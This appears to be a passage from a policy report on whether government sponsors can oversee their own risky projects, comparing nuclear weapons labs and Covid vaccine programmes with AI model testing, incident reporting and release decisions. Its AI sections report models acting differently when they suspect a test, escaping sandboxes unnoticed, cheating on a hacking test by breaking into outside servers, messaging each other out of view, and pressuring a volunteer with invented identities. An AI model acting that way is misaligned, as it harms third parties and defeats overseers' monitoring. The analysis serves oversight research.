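The conflict became obvious in a dispute over emergency cooling. A reactor that loses its cooling water can melt, so power plants have backup systems to flood the core. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, most of the backup water never reached the simulated core. The commission issued provisional standards and kept licensing plants. At hearings that began in January 1972 and lasted well over a year, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the standards, and some described pressure to keep bad news out of official reports. The commission had the country's best experts, and they had found the problem, which suggests that expertise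 alone does not make a sponsor a good judge of its own project.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The split was meant partly to end the conflict of interest between promoting and regulating nuclear power, but the White House also wanted a single agency for energy research after the oil embargo of 1973.

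The weapons laboratories stayed outside the new regulator's authority. The Atomic Energy Act had never required a license for plants that contractors ran on the old commission's behalf, and the 1974 law gave the regulator authority over only a few government facilities, such as certain demonstration reactors and storage sites for high-level waste. The reasons for the exception were secrecy and military need, since a regulator would have needed access to weapons designs and could have halted warhead production.

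In 1995 an advisory committee recommended outside regulation for nearly all of the Energy Department's nuclear sites. The department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then simulated such regulation at three sites. The commission's staff thought it was workable, but the department decided that the costs outweighed the benefits and dropped the idea in 1999. Congress could have imposed a regulator but did not, so in practice the department, as sponsor, decided whether to have one.

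Separating the regulator from the sponsor removes a reason to approve bad work, but it does not guarantee good judgment. Five years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission blamed the regulator, among others, finding that it was too absorbed in licensing new plants to pay enough attention to the safety of operating ones.

An AI project built for national security could easily fall under the same exception as the weapons laboratories. To prevent that, Congress would have to state that its testing law covers the government's own models.

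### How the weapons laboratories check themselves

Most safety checking at a weapons laboratory begins with the contractor. Its management and operating contract requires it to run an "assurance system", in which it inspects its own work, records and fixes problems, and reports the results to the Energy Department. Federal staff can then spend much of their time checking whether that system works instead of inspecting everything themselves. This makes good use of the people who know the equipment best, but it depends on federal staff being willing to step in.

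In July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's inspector general found broken cameras and a backlog of repairs. Some federal officials at the site had known about the backlog but believed they could not tell the contractor what to do, because the department relied on the contractor to assess its own performance. This was a security failure, but a laboratory that let an AI company grade its own safety tests could fail in the same way.

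The department also has its own inspectors. Federal staff at each site approve the safety analysis for hazardous buildings and watch the work, and a separate Office of Enterprise Assessments carries out inspections without reporting to the managers who run the programs. All of them still answer to the Secretary of Energy, who also has to deliver warheads on time. They can also be absent, as happened when funding lapsed at the start of fiscal 2026. The department sent home most of NNSA's federal staff for the first time in recent history, while contractors continued nuclear operations, according to an April letter from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2026).

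That board continued its oversight during the shutdown. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes it as the only federal agency that provides independent safety oversight at these sites. Its legal mission is to advise the Secretary "in the role of the Secretary as operator and regulator" (Atomic Energy Act, quoted in Sosson, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2026). The law therefore openly gives one official both jobs.

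The board cannot issue orders, and the department may reject its recommendations, though it must respond publicly. In 2019 the board made a recommendation about buildings at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. A fire after an earthquake could expose nearby workers to large doses of radiation. The department rejected the recommendation, so the board asked for yearly reports on improvements instead, but the report due in April 2026 did not arrive.

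### The safety board since 2025

The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in early 2025, when former chair Joyce Connery retired. Thomas Summers left on October 18, 2025, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). She was still the only member in July 2026. In November, Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) criticized the White House for still not nominating enough members.

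After a year without a quorum, the board can essentially offer only nonbinding advice, as The Spokesman-Review reported from GAO's findings. Its formal recommendations were never binding either, but they oblige the Secretary to reply in public, which informal advice does not. Congress made the shortage of members worse when it adopted a restriction for fiscal 2020 that generally bars them from serving past the end of their terms.

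The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access to information has also shrunk quickly. Every six months, the board must tell Congress about any requests for information that the Secretary of Energy has refused. In July 2025 it reported none (DNFSB, 2025). By January 2026 it was complaining of delays, and in July 2026 it listed eight explicit refusals and called the difficulties the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026).

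Many of the disputes involve a memorandum that senior department officials issued on March 10, 2026. According to the board's April letter on access (DNFSB, 2026), the officials claimed that the Secretary can deny access by deciding that a subject is outside the board's jurisdiction. The board replies that the law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board itself considers necessary. The day after the memorandum, NNSA paused its help with a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. A faulty tester could send current into a nuclear explosive. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the board has not had access to unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operating databases at the Nevada test site.

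The department is changing its safety rules at the same time:

- In May 2026 it added expiry provisions to several of its regulations.
- The board learned of a memorandum from the Secretary approving the removal of a principle called ALARA from all the department's rules. ALARA requires employers to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already under the legal limit. The department did not give the board the memorandum.
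- NNSA approved permanent exemptions from basic safety analysis requirements for two projects at Pantex. It refused to show the board the expert reviews behind them, because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes".
- The department stopped using its established process for letting its own safety experts and the board comment on draft rules.

This account comes mostly from the board, which is a party to the dispute. The department has an arguable point about jurisdiction, since some of the documents also cover buildings that the board does not oversee. Some of its officials also argue that a board without a quorum is not entitled to everything it requests. But the board is not very independent if the department can decide what it may see. The department is also trying to increase weapons production, and critics would expect a sponsor to loosen its own checks at such a time.

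Congress could create an outside checker for an AI project, modeled on the safety board but with stronger protections. Members could stay in office until the Senate confirmed their replacements, and a court could settle disputes over access within days. Without these protections, vacancies or access disputes could keep the checker from seeing much of the project.

### Vaccine trials and their independent monitors

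Operation Warp Speed's officials were in at least as much of a hurry, but they had less control over the tests. The National Institutes of Health helped design the late-stage trials of most of the program's vaccines so that they measured similar outcomes, chiefly confirmed cases of Covid with symptoms. This made it harder for a company to pick a measure that made its product look better.

A data and safety monitoring board watched the results while each trial was running. Its members were outside experts with no financial interest in the vaccine. The volunteers, the doctors treating them and the company's trial team did not know who had received the vaccine. Separate statisticians knew who was in which group and showed the board the results for each. The board could recommend continuing, pausing or stopping the trial at points set in advance, or whenever someone fell seriously ill. One board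 covered most of the trials with federal support, so it could compare side effects across vaccines, though Pfizer used a separate board.

This arrangement worked well in March 2021, when AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine had been 79% effective in its American trial. The board warned that the company might have used outdated data. Federal health officials published that concern within about a day, even though the government had spent heavily on the vaccine. AstraZeneca soon revised the figure slightly, to 76%.

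The monitoring board, like the nuclear safety board, could only advise. But here the company needed approval from the FDA, which would later examine the same data, so ignoring the monitors would have been risky.

Even so, the White House tried to influence the standard of proof. In autumn 2020 the FDA wanted companies to follow at least half their volunteers for two months after the final dose before applying for emergency authorization. The White House held up the guidance containing this standard, which made a vaccine before the November election unlikely. It gave way after the FDA included the standard in papers for an advisory meeting. This was the kind of pressure that critics predict, and an agency with legal power and a scientific reputation resisted it.

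### The Emergent plant in Baltimore

The program handled its factories less well. In June 2020 the government agreed to pay Emergent BioSolutions $628 million, largely to reserve space for making Covid vaccines at its Baltimore plant. An FDA inspector had visited in April and found poorly trained staff, weak control of records and inadequate measures against contamination. In June one of Warp Speed's own manufacturing experts warned that Emergent had too few trained quality staff and would need close monitoring.

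The sponsor kept using the plant, which was one of the few large American sites. Emergent made vaccine there for both AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found that material from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated a batch of its own vaccine, enough for up to 15 million doses. The government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of the plant and moved AstraZeneca's production elsewhere. After another FDA inspection in April, production stopped for more than three months.

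Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that quality failures at Emergent had led to the destruction of enough vaccine for nearly 400 million doses. They also found that, before an FDA visit, employees had removed labels marking questionable material. Johnson & Johnson caught the contaminated batch before shipping it, and the FDA had not yet cleared the plant to supply the American public.

The government's own expert identified the weakness about nine months before the contamination came to light, as defenders of state projects can point out, but the sponsor needed the doses and accepted the risk. An AI sponsor whose only capable laboratory had weak safeguards would face a similar temptation, and a model that had already caused harm would be harder to withdraw than a batch of vaccine.

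### American AI testing in 2026

The main American tester of frontier models is CAISI. In August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it examine their models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, and the government renegotiated the two older ones to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements also provide for joint research.

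CAISI does not build models, so it has less reason than a sponsor to pass a bad one. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business and has been taking shares in technology companies. This conflict is uncomfortably close to that of the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. CAISI's leaders also have little protection from removal. Axios reports that Chris Fall became director when Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days.

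President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, gave another part of the government a role in testing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, set out how it works:

1. Within 60 days, agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
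3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government, before offering it more broadly.

Participation is voluntary under the order, which sets no penalty for staying out and expressly rules out any mandatory license or approval. Levi and colleagues expect, however, that a company that refuses may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Companies that sell to the government may therefore not feel very free to decline.

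It makes sense to involve the NSA because it knows what skilled foreign hackers can do, and because a developer cannot train a model on secret test questions to improve its score. But outside scientists cannot check whether those questions are any good. The NSA may also want the abilities it is measuring, given its reported use of an Anthropic model on Chinese networks. It might judge a model's power accurately and still be too relaxed about the model's release to partners that include the NSA itself. The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never become a covered model.

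Officials finished the voluntary framework by August 3. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed this and a meeting with companies the next day, but gave no details of the contents. Four days later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details remained confidential. The public knew the outline from the June order, but not what would follow a worrying score or how officials would handle a disagreement with a developer. Officials could publish the rules for both while keeping the test questions secret.

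### Models that suspect a test

A tester with no reason to favor a project can still get a misleading result, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on research that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on December 2.

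A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. But suppose a model misbehaved in 10% of runs when it thought the situation was real and never when it suspected a test. If it suspected a test in 96 of 100 runs, testers would see misbehavior in only 0.4% of runs and would underestimate the real rate by a factor of 25.

Nobody knows how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for its Opus 5.5 model. The post criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. In earlier tests of two other Anthropic models, AISI could not rule out that they acted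 differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

Testers often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than expected. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, whereas the previous limit was about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also conclude that it was being tested without writing that down.

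AISI also had Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

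Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A government laboratory may have better physical security than an AI company, but it would also have to prevent agents from acting against real people during tests.

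### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could compare sponsors and outsiders by training hidden faults, such as a habit of leaking passwords, into copies of a model. They would mix these with sound copies and give the full set to both the sponsor's testers and an outside team. If one team caught 90% of the faults and the other 70%, about 60 faulty copies per team would usually be enough to show that the difference was not due to chance. They should also vary how artificial the tests look, to measure how much signs of testing change the models' behavior.

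If the sponsor's team did much better because of its classified knowledge, defenders of a state project would have a strong argument for keeping testing inside the government. But the experiment would measure skill without deadline pressure, and critics worry mainly about that pressure. At Emergent and in the emergency cooling dispute, government experts found the fault, but their superiors carried on anyway.

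Outsiders could measure the effect of pressure only if sponsors published their tests and pass marks before testing began, as vaccine developers did with their trial plans. They could then count how often officials lowered a pass mark or released a model that had failed, and compare projects the testers' own agency wanted with projects it did not. If the count stayed low for the wanted projects over several years, including some missed deadlines, that would be good evidence that a sponsor can judge itself.

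The Energy Department could provide some evidence now from its weapons laboratories. For each serious hazard of the past 20 years, the department could publish whether the contractor, federal staff or the safety board found it first, and how long the repair took. If the board rarely found anything that the others had missed, the case for an outside checker would be weaker than it looks.

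## Incident disclosure: who must be told, and how secrecy changes it

Even good tests miss faults, so someone has to report what goes wrong once a model is running. Supporters of state backing expect it to reveal more incidents, because a sponsor can demand reports and send inspectors, whereas a private company mostly decides what to admit. Critics expect it to reveal fewer, because they think officials will classify a secret project's failures and a sponsor with its own reputation at stake will want to hide them as much as the operator does.

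The two sides often have different audiences in mind. A sponsor needs to hear about an incident so it can fix the project, and an independent checker so it can judge the repair. Legislators may want to change the law or cut the budget, and the public may need to protect itself. Government projects have usually told the sponsor a good deal, but what they told everyone else has varied widely.

### Contamination at Rocky Flats

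The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. The government owned the plant, and Dow Chemical ran it until 1975, when the aerospace company Rockwell took over.

A fire in 1957 released plutonium, and the plant's neighbors heard little about it. In the following years, drums of contaminated oil leaked in an outdoor storage area, and wind carried plutonium off the site. After another large fire in 1969, independent scientists tested the soil outside the fence and found plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission then explained that much of it came from the leaking drums, which it had known about for years.

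The sponsor also knew about the plant's problems in the 1980s. An internal Energy Department memo from 1986 described some of the plant's waste facilities as plainly illegal, according to the FBI's application for a search warrant. The department still kept paying Rockwell bonuses, and GAO found in 1989 that these had not adequately reflected the plant's environmental and safety problems.

In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in March 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine, less than it had earned in bonuses. Prosecutors did not establish the most dramatic allegation, that the plant had secretly burned waste at night. They also charged no individuals. Members of the grand jury disagreed with that decision and wrote their own report, but a judge released only an edited version.

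Rocky Flats is strong evidence that a sponsor's right to demand reports is not enough. The department had much of the information, but it also needed the plutonium. It had long argued that the Atomic Energy Act barred environmental regulators from overseeing much of its radioactive waste. The public learned more from outsiders, who took soil samples and searched the site under a warrant, than it did through the contract. Later in 1992, Congress gave states the power to fine federal sites for breaking hazardous waste laws.

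### The Energy Department's occurrence reports

The department now has a much better system for informing itself. Its order on occurrence reporting, which binds contractors through their contracts, lists the events they must report, including injuries, fires, spills, safety equipment failures and near misses. The contractor normally has about two hours after discovering an event to decide how serious it is. It alerts federal staff and, within days, files a written report in a shared database, so laboratories can learn from one another's accidents. It later analyzes the causes of the more serious events.

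The system is especially useful because it covers near misses. A contractor must report a dropped load even if it hit nobody, so officials can correct a bad practice before it kills someone. But the contractor classifies its own events and may be tempted to choose a lower category.

Outsiders generally cannot search the database, but some of the information reaches the public through the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which uses occurrence reports and publishes short accounts of events at the weapons sites. That makes the board's recent trouble getting access to records more serious.

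The system also fits AI imperfectly, because the department designed it for physical hazards and handles security breaches through separate channels. If an AI agent at Los Alamos broke out of its test environment, the laboratory might treat the event as a computer security matter. The people handling it would probably want to know which files the agent had reached, but might be less interested in why it had tried to escape, which is what other AI developers would most need to know.

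### AstraZeneca's trial pause and its outdated data

On September 6, 2020, AstraZeneca paused its Covid vaccine trials around the world because a British volunteer had developed neurological symptoms. The public learned of the pause two days later from STAT, a health news site. According to The New York Times, company executives had spoken with the FDA that afternoon without mentioning the pause, and key FDA officials also learned of it from the news. The chief executive then described the volunteer's symptoms to investors on a private call, which STAT also reported.

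AstraZeneca may have broken no rule by waiting. A company running a trial generally has seven days to tell the FDA about an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction, and 15 days to report other serious unexpected reactions. The pause was a sign that the safety checks worked. But the government's promise of more than $1 billion did not ensure that the company told the regulator promptly. The American trial did not resume until late October, after the FDA had reviewed the case.

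The second problem was that AstraZeneca's March 2021 announcement relied on outdated data. The trial's monitoring board wrote to the company and federal health officials that newer data had put the vaccine's effectiveness between 69% and 74%, not the announced 79%. The officials published the board's concern shortly after midnight, and the letter soon reached the press.

In September the company controlled what the public was told. In March, however, an outside group already had the data and could see that the announcement was misleading. The officials who received the group's letter also had a reason to publish, since people would refuse a vaccine they did not trust. Once Covid vaccines were in use, anyone could report a suspected side effect to a publicly searchable federal database.

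SEMATECH shared technical information with its members and its sponsor but had no comparable duty to report accidents. The campaigners who asked about its dangerous chemicals never got a list of them.

### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had attacked real computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. In several of the tests, the models were supposed to have no internet access.

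The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test by finding the answers there. They carried out more than 17,000 automated actions, KQED reported. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible.

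OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier warnings. In late May, one of the company's teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board. They fixed some of the flaws, and testing resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, three days after the victim publicly disclosed the incident.

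The table's dates come from statements by OpenAI (2026), from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) and from a later OpenAI (2026) statement about outside testers. The company Irregular runs hacking tests for several developers.

| Incident | Discovery | Private notice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Alarm on July 19, link to Hugging Face found on July 20 | Hugging Face, by July 21 | July 21, full report on August 26 |
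| Anthropic models break into three organizations | July 24 | Irregular and the affected organizations, July 27 | July 30 |
| OpenAI model breaks into a website during Irregular's tests | By July 29 | OpenAI, July 29 | August 4 |
| Agents act against real people and organizations in AISI's tests | July 28 | OpenAI, August 3, and GitHub before publication | August 4 |

Each organization published within about a week of recognizing the problem, though in some cases recognizing it took much longer. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the company found all three of its incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

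Meta disclosed a similar incident on August 5. It blamed a setup error by Irregular that gave a model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google, by contrast, had known since July that one of its models had entered other companies' systems, but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked, according to press reports quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Google said the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Other developers could learn from a near miss of this kind, even if those facts may justify less alarm.

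Legislators mostly learned what the companies chose to publish. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that the company's disclosure raised "fundamental questions" about its safeguards. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI with little success. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its agents' behavior. But they could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

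AISI is the only government body in the table, and it was fairly open about its incident. Its agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 test runs, and one had invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering this and published a technical report a week later. The case shows that a public body can promptly disclose an embarrassing failure. But AISI was testing other organizations' models and had no secret project or product to protect, so its conduct is weaker evidence of how a sponsor would behave.

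### Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that include incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that all three use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It has four categories:

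1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

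The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's controls, but it was less clear that they had tried to deceive the company. Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk would be hardest to establish. A California official told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

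In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Under New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, developers have 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

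The public will see little of what California receives. Members of the public can report incidents, according to the text of *SB 53*, the state's law, but developers' reports are confidential and exempt from the public records law. Large developers also submit confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and national security, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. From 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

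California's law only partly covers work for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, as does the FRONTIER Act's. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If a model being built for the Pentagon injured a technician in California, and the contract forbade the company to reveal classified failures, the company could argue that it cannot tell the state. A federally run laboratory would be even harder for any state to oversee, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government without its consent.

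Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody is hurt. A company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and the details later. This is better than the present definition, which requires officials to know how dangerous an event was before anyone has to report it to them. It would produce more reports of minor events, but the Energy Department already manages that by sorting events into levels.

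There is still no comparable federal duty. The White House's unpublished testing framework is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

### The dispute over cryptography research

The federal government can still influence what companies disclose, as it did in a dispute over encryption at the end of 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been privately warning the NSA and CAISI about their progress since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

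The NSA asked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to pause their research on AI code-breaking, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anonymous sources said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October and Google's work had almost stopped by November. OpenAI had also paused. The sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work, limits on what customers could ask commercial models to do, and a right for the agency to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be binding.

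The public heard on December 2, when three federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out. In their statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". They named no affected algorithm, withheld their methods and the dates of their discoveries, and did not mention a pause.

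Officials have good reasons for caution. A method for breaking widely used encryption could expose bank transfers and private messages, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role on a podcast, saying officials should decide who sees what, and when.

Critics answer that other countries can do the same mathematics and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). Large companies and independent experts also argue that the controls would themselves damage national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). Even Anthropic and OpenAI, though cooperating, cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries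 from making similar discoveries.

Officials could warn people without revealing the weaknesses because a replacement already existed. The government's newer encryption standards rely on different mathematics, so users could switch without knowing exactly what was wrong with the old ones. Without a replacement, a vague warning would have been much less useful, and the case for telling outside cryptographers would have been stronger.

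The proposed right to a first look is harder to defend, because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. The government has a process for deciding whether to report software flaws or keep them for spying, but it can go wrong. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, until hackers obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw. Others then used the tool in the worldwide WannaCry attack of 2017. If the agency gets the first look at AI discoveries, another body should receive them at the same time and have the power to require a warning.

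VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the handling of the encryption findings was sensible. Voters cannot judge whether it was sensible, because they do not know which models officials stopped or why.

### Classification and trade secrets

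Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials may classify information if its release could damage national security and if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. They may not classify it to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. The Atomic Energy Act separately makes nuclear weapons design information secret from the moment anyone creates it.

Officials would usually find it hard to classify a company's own incident report on a commercial model, unless it contained government secrets. They could classify the same report from a government laboratory much more easily, because a contractor would have produced it for the government. State backing can therefore give officials a power of secrecy they would otherwise lack.

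The ban on hiding mistakes is difficult to enforce because outsiders cannot see what officials have hidden. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The government refused to release the accident report, saying it would reveal military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment.

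Classifying an incident report mainly keeps it from the public and independent scientists. Congressional committees can still read it, and an outside inspector can be cleared to read it, but legislators depend on officials to tell them that the report exists.

Trade secrets are the more common reason for not disclosing incidents that involve commercial products. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information, and a separate law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. In 2019 the Supreme Court made withholding easier by ruling that an agency need not show that release would cause a company substantial competitive harm. A developer that normally keeps incident reports private, and gives them to an agency on a promise of confidentiality, can therefore expect most of the contents to stay private. To prevent this,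 a sponsor could require in the contract a public version of each report that gives the date, harm and cause but omits technical details that would help an attacker.

### Protection for contractors' staff

When official reports fail, the public may depend on an employee who speaks up. Jim Stone, an engineer at Rocky Flats, warned Rockwell about problems with its waste systems, and after losing his job he went to the FBI. He also sued Rockwell under a law that lets people who expose fraud against the government share the money recovered. A jury found against Rockwell, but in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that Stone could not collect. He had predicted that blocks of waste mixed with cement would fail, but they failed for a different reason after he left.

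Federal law now forbids most government contractors from punishing employees for reporting a serious danger to public health or safety, gross waste, or a violation of law connected with a contract. Employees can report to members of Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. An employee who is punished for reporting complains to the agency's inspector general and can later go to court. Separate rules protect nuclear workers at Energy Department sites.

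The law does not protect an employee who goes straight to a newspaper. It also excludes much intelligence work, where staff have narrower protections that the executive branch enforces itself. Coverage is less certain under an other transaction agreement, because such an agreement is neither an ordinary procurement contract nor a grant. The agency and the company could remove that doubt by writing the protection into the agreement.

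Security clearances make employees more vulnerable to retaliation. A researcher cannot work on a classified project without one, and courts rarely review an agency's decision to revoke it. If the NSA required clearances for cryptography research, it could revoke those of scientists at private companies who had criticized it, and they could lose their jobs.

California protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general or federal authorities, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer whose job doesn't include this work and who discovered a hidden accident would have to rely on other laws for protection.

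### Records that would settle the dispute

Counting published incidents cannot show whether state backing helps, because a project that hides everything would have the best record. For each incident, researchers would need the dates when the operator discovered it and when the sponsor, an independent checker, Congress and the public each learned of it. They could then compare the delays for incidents of similar severity across government laboratories, publicly funded companies and purely private ones. The Energy Department could supply many of these dates from its occurrence reports, and AI companies could supply theirs from the 2026 investigations.

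The researchers would also have to estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Suppose a sponsor's log lists 40 incidents, and outside auditors who read the raw records of the same tests find 30, including 20 that are in the log. The log then contains two-thirds of the incidents the auditors found. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten incidents are missing from both. The true number could be higher, because an incident that is hard for one team to notice is probably hard for the other too.

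Auditors with security clearances could do this for a secret project and publish only the totals and the delays. If state-backed projects logged a larger share of their incidents than private companies did, and told checkers and Congress just as quickly, supporters would have good evidence for their view. If the logs were complete but incidents were rarely reported to anyone beyond the sponsor, the critics would be right about secrecy.

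## Deployment decisions: who can approve, refuse or stop a release

An incident report prevents further harm only if someone who reads it can stop the model. Some people would leave that decision to the developer because its engineers know best where the model fails. Others would give the government customer the final decision about its own uses of the model, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Advocates of an independent checker argue that neither should decide alone, because the developer earns money from a release and the customer wants the product.

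Authority over a release consists of four powers that different bodies can hold: approving it, refusing it, setting conditions on how people use the model, and withdrawing it later. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can never withdraw them. A company that sells a model to the Army can write conditions into the contract, but may have no way to check whether soldiers follow them.

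### Emergency authorization of the Covid vaccines

In a declared emergency, the FDA may authorize a vaccine it has not fully approved. To do so, it must reasonably believe that the vaccine may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. "May be effective" is a low standard, so authorization depends heavily on how strictly the agency applies it.

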